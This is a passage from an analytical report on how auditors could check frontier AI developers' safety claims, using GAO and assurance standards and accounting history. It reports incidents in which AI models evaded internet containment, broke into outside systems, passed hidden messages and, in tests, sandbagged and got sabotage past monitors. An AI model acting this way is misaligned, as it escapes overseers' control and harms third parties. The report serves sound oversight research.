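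Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. A model might do something in a simulation that it would never do to a real person, much as someone might rob a bank in a video game. A developer could use this to dismiss a bad result. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated when they were real, which is a good reason not to accept that excuse too easily. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

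Newer models attacked less often in the tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Anthropic could have trained the newer models better, or the models could have become better at noticing tests. Either would reduce the number of attacks in the tests, so counting attacks can't settle the disagreement. An auditor would want records of how the models behave in real use and an estimate of how much misbehaviour Anthropic's monitoring misses.

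Testers could try to make their exercises more realistic, but this carries risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given models internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, which let the models reach real people. AISI has since tightened its restrictions on internet access and added real-time monitoring. This was the right decision, but a more restricted environment is less like the one an attacker works in, and a model may recognise it more easily as a test.

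### When the developer supplies the evidence

An auditor of an AI company would have to check the company's own evidence, much as the licensing office's auditor might compare database entries with paper files. GAO also lets auditors test the procedures behind the information and ask managers to confirm in writing that it is accurate and complete. Auditors have to assess computer data whether the company provides it or they extract it themselves.

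Anthropic has stated that certain behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An auditor could ask who decides what counts as a case and recalculate the figure from the logs. Running known examples of the behaviour through the monitor to see how many it catches would be more informative. If it catches half of them, the true rate may be around twice the reported one. GAO considers evidence more reliable when an organisation has effective controls over it, so the auditor should also look at how the company finds its own errors. OpenAI's correction of its misconfigured health test is mildly reassuring, though catching the mistake before publication would have been better.

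An auditor needs a list of every run of a test, including the ones that staff abandoned or considered faulty. This requirement is easy to overlook. If a safeguard has only a 20% chance of passing a test on any one attempt, a company that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, and it could publish that result without writing anything false.

Readers of published evaluations can rarely make such checks. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. The reports usually explained what the testers had evaluated and how. They were much less informative about the circumstances:

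| Information in the report | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| The access and resources they had | 7 |
| How they were chosen, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| Peer review or another quality check before publication | 4 |
| When the results would become out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection, conflicts or contracts mostly did so for the people who provided human comparison scores, not for the evaluators. Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card", a short structured account of who did the work, what access they had, who paid them and what would make the results obsolete, such as heavy retraining of the model.

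The study scored only how much a report disclosed, so its scores don't measure how good the testing was. Some reports have improved since early 2025. SecureBio, for instance, clearly stated which variants of GPT-6.2 Astra it had tested and which filters were on. But the omissions matter to an auditor, because an outside test is normally stronger evidence than a company's own only if the tester is knowledgeable and unbiased. Readers can't tell whether the tester meets those conditions without information about its contract and funding.

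### How testers could improve the evidence

Testers can do something about most of these problems. One remedy is stronger *elicitation*, which means trying harder to draw out everything a model can do. When a model scored low on ARC-AGI-3, puzzled OpenAI staff read through its attempts and found that the harness was holding it back. They had an obvious incentive to investigate, because a high score on a puzzle test is good publicity. A company has less reason to question a low score on a bioweapons test, since that result is convenient. An auditor could ask whether the developer put as much effort into raising its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities as on tests where a high score is flattering.

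Using several measures also helps, provided they differ in method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several maths benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. But tests can also converge because they share a method. In one of Desai and colleagues' analyses, sharing a response and scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. Tests that used a language model as the judge especially tended to resemble one another. Five refusal tests with the same automated judge might therefore be closer to one measurement than to five. A developer would get better evidence by combining, for example, a benchmark with a human trial and records of real misuse.

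Deeper access would let auditors look for test questions in the training data, inspect failed runs and read the model's reasoning, none of which they can do with a score alone. AISI's researchers learned from Mythos 5's reasoning that the model had treated real people as simulated. Deeper access isn't a complete solution, because the researchers also found that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

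The easiest remedy is for developers to state the limits of their evidence. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specified which risks they left out. A developer could narrow its claims, as an auditor with imperfect evidence can, by replacing "our model refuses dangerous requests" with "this version refused 98% of these 500 requests in October, with all filters on". The second claim is less impressive, but somebody could check it. But the public mostly wants to know whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and a company could publish dozens of accurate narrow statements without answering that question.

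### Which claims the evidence supports

Current evaluations provide fairly good evidence for claims that a model *can* do something, because a bad test harness can hide an ability but will rarely make a model appear to have one it lacks. The main exceptions are memorised answers and faulty grading, which an auditor can look for by setting new tasks and checking a sample of the grades by hand.

Evidence that something has gone wrong is similarly strong. The July incident showed that Mythos 5 will sometimes act against real people, and clean tests afterwards, however many, could not disprove that it had done so. Claims that a safeguard blocked particular attacks in a stated configuration are also well supported.

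Comparisons between two models on the same tasks are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. OpenAI used the same tasks to compare the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which removed many possible errors. But if the newer model recognises simulations more often, some of the measured improvement may disappear in real use.

The evidence is weakest for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will almost never misbehave in ordinary use. To support the first claim, a developer would have to show that nobody could elicit the ability with a better harness. The second requires tests in which the model behaves as it does in real work, or very good monitoring of the real work. A claim that overall risk is low usually depends on both of these claims, and on assumptions about attackers and victims that no test of the model can check.

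## Audits that can proceed without settled criteria

Auditors can do some kinds of work without a settled standard. According to GAO, an engagement's objective determines its type, and the types differ in the criteria they need and in what the auditor may conclude.

| Form of engagement | What it needs as a criterion | What the report may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Performance audit of current status | Only that the description be accurate and leave out nothing significant | What the situation is |
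| Prospective analysis | Stated assumptions that the auditor can test | What would follow from the assumptions, and how well founded they are |
| Performance audit with criteria the auditor develops | Suitable criteria, discussed with the audited body | Findings and recommendations |
| Attestation examination | Suitable criteria that readers can see | An opinion on whether the subject matter meets the criteria, or whether a claim about it is fairly stated |
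| Attestation review | The same | Whether the auditor knows of any material change that is needed |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Procedures that the users of the report have agreed on | What the procedures found, with no opinion |

OpenAI's system for halting its research models is a good test case for such audits. In July 2026 the company's models, mainly an unreleased research model, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November post, describes a central "Control Room" that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

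### Describing the current situation

Sometimes a legislator only wants to know what a company is doing. A performance audit can have an objective about current status, and the auditor can then answer the question by reporting the condition alone. The auditor still needs enough evidence for what GAO calls reasonable assurance that the description is accurate, reliable and free of significant omissions.

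For the halting system, the auditor could take a list of running jobs from the computing cluster's own records and check how many of them the Control Room can stop. If it could stop 1,180 out of 1,200, the auditor would report that figure and identify the other 20 jobs, but could not conclude that 20 is too many.

A plain inventory can be useful. For nearly a year, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its contractors. An auditor who had listed every route to the models in mid-2025, and the filters on each, would probably have found the gap without needing a rule about contractors.

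Choosing what to describe takes judgment, though. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A report that gave only the 35 seconds could be accurate and still mislead readers about how quickly the company stops a misbehaving model, because most of the delay can come before anyone gives the order.

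### Testing a forecast

In a prospective analysis, the auditor can test the assumptions behind a developer's plans. Suppose a developer plans to review its defences once a year, assuming that breaking into a company network with AI will cost about as much next December as it does now. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports relevant figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The median successful attack on a simulated network cost $429 in model usage with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a fall of 61%.

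Two models are too few to establish a trend, so the auditor couldn't predict the cost a year from now. But the auditor could report that the evidence doesn't support assuming the cost will stay the same, and could show how the plan would fare if the cost halved every six months, without claiming that it will.

AISI's experience is a reason for caution about such forecasts. The institute spent five months building the simulated network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer, but the Astra models broke into it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. If forecasters with unusually good access to the models keep guessing too low, an auditor should ask a developer for a range instead of relying on a single best estimate.

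### Criteria that the auditor develops

Where no rule exists, performance auditors can write a criterion and discuss it with the audited body, as INTOSAI expects. For example, to set how soon OpenAI should stop a model after an alert that it has reached the internet, an auditor could start from evidence about how quickly a model can do damage. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on AISI's network took 5 hours and 18 minutes. That network was well protected, and attacks on many real networks would succeed sooner, so the auditor might propose a limit of one hour.

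OpenAI might reply that most alerts are false alarms and that stopping every job within an hour would waste a lot of work. The auditor could then limit the one-hour rule to confirmed internet access and allow longer for other alerts. Discussion helps find problems like this, but the company doesn't have to agree with the final criterion. If it doesn't, the report should explain the disagreement. The auditor should also settle the criterion before measuring the response times, to avoid choosing a limit in order to get a particular answer.

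The September response was an hour and a half too slow by this criterion. The auditor could report that as a finding and recommend a faster procedure, but couldn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule, because there wasn't one.

Another auditor might have chosen four hours and found no problem, so readers need to see the reasoning behind the limit. The method works best where evidence narrows the choice, such as test results showing how fast a model attacks. It works much less well for deciding how high a probability of catastrophe is acceptable, because tests can't determine how much risk the public should bear and nobody has given auditors the authority to decide.

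### Attestation and its preconditions

Unlike a performance audit, an attestation engagement requires someone other than the auditor to take responsibility for the subject matter or for a claim about it. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, and its American counterpart, AT-C 105, govern much of this work. Both set preconditions for accepting an engagement, including that the criteria are suitable and available to the intended readers. Under ISAE 3000, if the preconditions aren't met and the accountant can't get them fixed, the accountant should turn down the assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

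Some AI safety claims would pass this check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims that the company has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in its external deployment, meaning every use in which the model can operate software tools. An accountant could compare the usage and monitoring records to look for uses that the monitor missed.

In an *examination*, the accountant would collect enough evidence for reasonable assurance, the same level as in an audit of financial statements, and give an opinion on whether the claim was fairly stated. In a *review*, the accountant would do less work and give only limited assurance, perhaps reporting that they knew of no material changes the claim needed.

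GAO's Yellow Book does not allow auditors to use review-level work to report on internal control or compliance with laws. A review would therefore not be enough to answer the White House accord's question of whether a company's controls operate as intended. The companies that signed the accord don't have to follow the Yellow Book, so readers of the resulting reports should check how much assurance the auditor gave.

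Other claims would fail before any testing began. Anthropic calls its safeguards "strong," which gives an accountant nothing to measure against. The federal government's confidential framework for testing models may have excellent criteria, but the public can't see them, so an accountant could not issue an ordinary public report on whether a model had met them.

### Procedures without an opinion

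An insurer that wants to know whether the Control Room works could avoid most of these difficulties by asking for *agreed-upon procedures*. The insurer and OpenAI might agree that an accountant will issue 50 halt orders at random times over a month and measure the time from each order to the model's last output. The accountant might then report that 48 jobs stopped within 35 seconds, one took 41 seconds and one took six minutes.

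The accountant gives no opinion on whether these results are good. The insurer might disregard the job that took six minutes, or it might double the premium. According to GAO, the specified parties agree on the procedures and are responsible for whether those procedures are sufficient. Only those parties are meant to use the report.

This suits an insurer with its own engineers. It suits the public much less well, since they had no part in choosing the procedures and may not notice what they leave out. For example, if OpenAI's staff knew when each order was coming, the same 50 measurements would reveal little about an ordinary night shift. A company could also truthfully advertise that an independent accountant had tested its halting system, and many readers would assume that the accountant had approved it.

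### Two parts of frontier AI auditing

The proposal for frontier AI auditing from Brundage and colleagues combines several of these forms. The first part of its two-part definition is third-party "verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims". This resembles attestation because the auditor checks a statement the developer has made, and it fails in the same way when the statement is vague.

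In the second part, auditors evaluate a developer's systems and practices "against relevant standards". This is closer to a performance audit, because the auditor can examine something the developer has never mentioned.

Auditing a company's practices as well as its claims matters most when the company makes few claims. If audits covered only claims, a developer could shrink its audit by publishing less, and a frank company would face more scrutiny than a secretive one. An auditor who can also start from the company's practices might ask which traffic bypasses its filters, regardless of what the company has published about them.

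Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the company's preferred approach. They want auditors to look at the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Six months later, an OpenAI research model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and an audit limited to the company's public products would not have covered it.

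The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies fairly heavily on information from the company and can mainly report on a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information, reduces reliance on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. It is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
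- AAL-3 continues in this direction, with the auditor taking fewer assumptions for granted and examining more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

The obstacles to the top two levels are technical and organisational. To rule out deception, an auditor would presumably need to know that the company had not hidden a training run, edited its logs or supplied a safer model for testing than the one it deployed. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early pilot audits to make this level of assurance possible.

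A recent OpenAI program has some of the arrangements AAL-2 would need. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Whether the program meets AAL-2 depends on how much of the company the assessors can examine and how far they can check what staff tell them.

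An assurance level describes how certain an audit's findings are, which readers could easily mistake for how safe the system is. An AAL-4 audit might establish beyond serious doubt that a filter stops 91% of dangerous requests, but the auditor would still need a criterion to judge whether 91% is good enough.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives an auditor criteria for that one system, because each step in the argument is something that ought to be true. A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the run won't cause severe harm outside the company, for three reasons:

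1. The model can't reach the internet.
2. If it does, monitoring will detect this within 15 minutes.
3. Staff will then stop the model before it can cause severe harm.

An auditor can check the evidence for each of the three steps, then ask whether together they support the main claim. An incident like the one in September would contradict the first step and support the second. Whether the third holds would depend on how much harm the model could do in two and a half hours.

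OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". The company admits that it is difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

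By the time of its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the review assesses the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

The stages need different arguments. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model for work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The first step in the example would then be false by design, and OpenAI would have to rely more on the model's alignment and filters.

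The main objection to safety cases is that the developer chooses the argument, including the hazards it covers. In July, OpenAI's agents used an internal service for software packages to get online and to leave each other messages, although the company had meant to keep them separate. A safety case from June could have contained excellent evidence that the agents had no direct internet connection without mentioning the package service, and an auditor who checked only the steps in the argument would have passed it.

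The developer also chooses the main claim. The Hugging Face break-in would disprove a claim that "the model won't enter anyone else's systems", but not a claim that "the model won't cause severe harm" if severe harm means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as it does in OpenAI's framework.

Auditors can reduce the first problem by looking for missing hazards and trying to build the best argument that the system is *unsafe*. They have more to examine when the developer gives its argument as well as its conclusion. METR, for example, was able to find that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate. The second problem is harder to fix from outside, because someone other than the developer would have to decide what the safety case must show and how strong the evidence must be.

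### A finding on "Critical" cyber capability

OpenAI's claim that its Astra models have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity can be turned into an audit finding fairly easily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the criterion, which a model can meet in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
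- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end.

OpenAI's own evidence for the first includes successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These attacks are impressive, but an auditor would want more examples before accepting that the model can do this in "many" systems.

The second has strong independent evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Nobody helped the models, and both versions of Astra formed hypotheses, ran experiments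 and built their own tools.

That is the condition, and AISI concluded that it supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The limits of the test affect the finding in different ways:

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. But the criterion concerns the models' capabilities, which the safeguards could have hidden.

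Thesis9 notes that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. If a target must have active defenders to count as "hardened", AISI has not shown that the models can beat a hardened target.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but it did not give them login details. In effect, they began like an attacker who already had a foothold. This is the most awkward limitation, because the criterion requires an attack from beginning to end, and the models may have skipped part of the beginning.

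GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78% (0.78<sup>12</sup> is roughly 0.05). But all 12 runs were against the same network, which was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The *cause* of a finding normally explains a shortfall. Here the models met the threshold, so the auditor would instead ask whether their ability or the setup error explains the result. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, as seems likely, its failures show that the error alone was not enough for a model to pass. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, which should provide a better answer.

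The *effect* within OpenAI is that its framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Outside OpenAI, the potential effect is that someone who got around those safeguards could attack a well-protected network for a few hundred dollars. The auditor should call this a potential effect because the test didn't measure harm to real companies.

The finding might read: "With its cyber safeguards off and some initial access, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a hardened but unmonitored network in all 12 runs, without human help. This is strong evidence that the model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold." A reader could dispute the meaning of "hardened" or "end-to-end", but would know exactly what the dispute was about. Those two ambiguities matter much less because OpenAI accepts the rating.

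### A finding on "sufficient" safeguards

In the same September post, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". An auditor could try to build a finding from this claim in the same way.

There is plenty of evidence about the condition. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

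Some of the evidence counts against the claim. OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results came mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. Still, monitoring is one of the safeguards that the claim relies on.

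The auditor can't reach a finding by comparing this evidence with the criterion, because OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much is sufficient. A refusal rate of 91.5% would pass if the framework required the model to refuse 90% of such requests, but fail if it required 95%.

Comparing Astra with Sol doesn't solve the problem, because Astra, the newer model, is also more dangerous when its safeguards fail. Suppose attackers send each model 1,000 of these requests. At the tested rates, Sol would go along with 410 and Astra with 85. If 1% of Sol's answers and 20% of Astra's led to a successful attack (both figures are invented), there would be about four successful attacks with Sol and 17 with Astra. A model could therefore have much better safeguards than its predecessor and still pose a greater risk.

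Without a level to compare the condition with, the auditor can't establish a shortfall, and so can't identify its cause or report its effect. More testing would make the 91.5% more precise, but the auditor still couldn't complete the finding.

OpenAI could allow the audit to resume by making a more specific commitment, such as promising that a skilled team would need at least 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak. AISI built one for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours of testing. If a team broke Astra's safeguards in 60 hours, the auditor would have a shortfall of 440 hours, and could look for its cause in the design of the filters and estimate how many attackers had the skill and patience to spend 60 hours. Someone would still have to justify the choice of 500 hours.

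Until the criteria are settled, the auditor can report on the procedure by checking whether OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees their decisions each did their job before the release.

The auditor could also make the vague criterion the subject of a finding. The criterion for that finding could be one of OpenAI's stated aims for its framework, to "build confidence that we are meeting our commitments". The condition would be that the framework sets no level at which safeguards become sufficient. The cause would be that OpenAI leaves this to the judgment of its advisers and leaders, and the effect would be that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its commitment when it released Astra. This finding would have all four elements, although it wouldn't establish whether the safeguards are good enough.

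## Whether auditing should wait for standards

Auditors can already do useful work on AI safety without settled criteria, but that doesn't mean they should. If readers trust these early audits too much, the public could end up worse informed than with no audits.

### What NTIA heard in 2024

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, asked the public how to hold AI companies to account. *AI System Evaluations*, part of NTIA's March 2024 report, reports that commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria for every aspect of a system.

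PwC, an accounting firm, objected to using the word "audit" where there was no generally accepted body of standards, because readers wouldn't know how much work the auditor had done, how much assurance the report gave or whether the auditor was qualified (quoted in NTIA's *Role of Standards*, 2024). BSA, a software trade group, expected the quality of audits to vary because auditors would use different benchmarks.

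The security firm Trail of Bits saw less need for benchmarks. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* summarises the firm's view that audits should assess performance against verifiable claims. If a company claims that its filter blocks 95% of a certain attack, an auditor can check the claim without an industry standard for filters.

Some of the commenters had an interest in the answer. BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, which both said that standards for outside assessment were immature, represent companies that might have to undergo the audits. PwC sells audits and would probably sell more if there were standards. Their point about readers is still a good one.

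NTIA took a middle position. It wanted audits to be able to validate, at least, a company's claims about its system's performance and limitations and about its governance controls. It also recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems, where regulators have the authority to require them. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) suggests that the auditor may have to weigh several factors where no consensus standard exists, and calls it critical to disclose the audit's scope and method.

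Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, disagreed with the emphasis on regulation. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing field and that companies should spend their money on engineers instead of auditors and lawyers.

By 2026 the argument was mostly about what has to come first and who should be in charge. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in development. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous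 audit.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework on similar grounds, saying that it reads like a list of obligations and leaves out the earlier steps that requirements such as third-party audits depend on. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* treats open questions about a new oversight body as design problems rather than reasons to delay. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that missing technical standards make assessments inconsistent, but wants evaluation science and tools to advance alongside longer-term standards.

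### Audit-washing

NTIA credits Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, with the term *audit-washing*. It means using weak audit criteria to misrepresent what an AI system is like, how well it works or how risky it is. Their concern leads to an argument for waiting:

1. Many readers give a company credit for passing an audit without looking at what the auditor checked.
2. Without agreed criteria, a company can choose weak ones and find an auditor willing to use them.
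3. A company can therefore gain trust through an audit without becoming any safer.
4. Misplaced trust can do more harm than no trust, so auditors should wait for clear criteria.

The first three steps are plausible. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, an earlier version of the paper, warns that a bad audit is "at best meaningless" and may even excuse the harms it was meant to reduce.

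The last step is weaker, because companies won't stop commissioning audits while they wait for standards. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, although the field had no widely used standards. The White House accord's signatories are also due to hire auditors before they adopt their own standards. Goodman and Trehu recommend greater specification and more independent auditors, which doesn't require anyone to stop auditing.

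An auditor can also make the second step harder by publishing the criterion and explaining who chose it. A defender of waiting could answer that most people will only ever see the words "independently audited". That is a good reason to follow PwC's advice about the word "audit". For example, an auditor who has tested one filter can call the report a test of that filter.

### Turning safety into records

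In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing through British institutions, including hospitals and universities. An auditor can't sit in on every operation or lecture. She checks the system that managers use to control quality, and the organisation builds a system that she can check. Applied to AI, Power's critique goes roughly like this:

1. Auditors mostly check things that leave records.
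2. An organisation that expects an audit will produce those records and put effort into whatever they cover.
3. If nobody has agreed what good performance is, the records tend to become its definition.
4. Auditing AI developers now could therefore turn "safety" into whatever developers find easy to document.

For example, an auditor might check whether staff close every safety alert within an hour. Staff would soon learn to close alerts quickly, perhaps without reading them, and the company's record would improve.

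This is a serious problem, but waiting for standards wouldn't solve it. An agreed one-hour rule would give staff the same incentive. New York's Local Law 144 sets a precise formula for measuring bias, but an employer can comply by publishing a bad result. Developers also choose what to measure when nobody audits them.

Open-ended audits may even have an advantage. Geiger and colleagues (2024) distinguish audits that consider only issues reducible to formal standards from audits that also consider wider concerns. None of the audits they studied resolved the dispute between the people involved, but the audits still had some value because they opened up negotiation about how institutions used algorithms. An auditor with a fixed list of criteria might have certified the system and expected everyone to drop their objections.

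Auditors can also rely less on records. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But auditors who work beside a company's staff may befriend them and become reluctant to criticise.

### Checklists that outlive their purpose

Early criteria could also last too long:

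1. Companies and auditors build their procedures around the first criteria they get, which makes the criteria costly to change.
2. The first criteria for AI will reflect today's systems and today's ideas about risk.
3. AI systems and their risks change quickly.
4. Early criteria will therefore keep auditors busy with things that no longer matter much.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program that in early 2023 used several copies of a model to carry out projects with many steps. People had assumed that models which only produced text couldn't do this. An audit of the model as a chatbot could have been accurate and still missed this use.

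They also expect fixed limits to become targets. If a regulator allows a bias score of up to 10 and reducing bias costs money, companies have a reason to stop at 9.9. And if the test is public, its questions or similar ones may end up in the training data.

Manheim and colleagues conclude that static standards can do active harm, but this isn't a reason to wait, because a standard finished in 2029 after careful study will also go out of date. An auditor can instead write a criterion for one audit and replace it in the next. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the key assumptions behind them stop being true. However, changing criteria make it harder to tell whether a company has improved since last year.

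### Company audits before accounting standards

The argument for starting now is that auditors learn which criteria they need by trying to audit. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from the advocacy group Fathom, argues that every recognised assurance profession developed through experience, usually after market failures and crises.

Price Waterhouse certified US Steel's accounts for 1902, more than 30 years before the American accountants' institute adopted even a short list of accounting principles. During those decades, auditors could approve the accounts of two honest companies that valued similar factories differently.

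In 1932 a committee of the institute wrote to the New York Stock Exchange about this problem. The committee preferred to let each company choose its own methods within broad limits, rather than have some authority choose detailed rules for every company. Each company would have to disclose its methods and use the same ones every year. The letters, published in 1934 as *Audits of Corporate Accounts*, also proposed five principles, such as not counting a profit before it has been realised, normally through a sale. Auditors would then report whether the company had consistently applied accepted principles in its accounts.

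This compromise would suit AI quite well. Developers already choose and publish their own safety frameworks, but they can change them between models. Even without agreement on the right thresholds, an auditor could report whether a developer had judged its new model by the same tests and thresholds as its last one, and list every change.

The history also shows that practice wasn't enough. The letters followed the crash of 1929, and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave the federal government power over the accounts of listed companies. The new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) largely let private bodies write the accounting rules, but it could have stepped in. The present private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), dates only from 1973.

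Some rules came from failed audits. In 1938 McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was found to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in warehouses. Its auditors had followed the customs of the time, which didn't require them to inspect the stock or ask customers whether they owed the company money. The profession made both checks standard in 1939, after investors had already lost money.

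### Early performance audits

Government auditors also started before they had standards. In 1967 Congress asked GAO to examine federal anti-poverty programs, including how well they met their goals, and GAO reported in 1969. The first Yellow Book followed in 1972 and extended government auditing beyond accounts and compliance to efficiency and program results. GAO added its current discussion of suitable criteria only in 2018, after auditors had been choosing criteria for more than 40 years.

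GAO's auditors had advantages that AI auditors lack. Congress had usually stated a program's purpose, if only vaguely, so an auditor of a job training scheme at least knew it was meant to get people into work. GAO also had legal rights to government records and didn't depend on fees from the agencies it criticised. AI auditors mostly get their access, and often their income, through contracts with the developer.

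### How far the history applies to AI

Accountants in the 1930s were catching up with a subject that changed slowly, and a factory's accounts looked much the same in 1934 as in 1924. AI changes faster. An international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to figures NTIA cites, and a leading developer might release about ten major models in that time.

Unlike a warehouse, an AI model can also behave differently depending on who examines it. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the identity they presented. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer revealed that they had recognised the person.

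The biggest difference between financial and AI audits is how quickly auditors find out that they were wrong. Suppose each company's annual audit has a 1% chance of missing a disastrous problem that then comes to light. With 4,000 listed companies, the accounting profession would learn from about 40 failures a year. With six frontier AI developers, auditors would wait about 17 years on average for one failure, and nobody would want to learn from a failure that was a catastrophe.

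Auditors would get faster feedback on ordinary failures. After models broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tightened their controls within months. Jailbreaks appear all the time. Auditors can therefore probably develop good standards for containment, logging and filter testing through practice, and there is little reason to delay audits in those areas. They are much less likely to learn from practice what probability of a catastrophe is acceptable, or whether an estimate of one in a million is right.

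NTIA also suggested that auditors document their work so that others can evaluate it against future standards, according to Hogan Lovells' *NTIA issues report on recommended federal government actions to promote accountable AI*. For AI, this would mean keeping the test questions, the failed runs, the settings and preferably the model itself. If someone shows in 2028 that a 2026 test was badly designed, auditors could redo it on the same model.

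### A standards board

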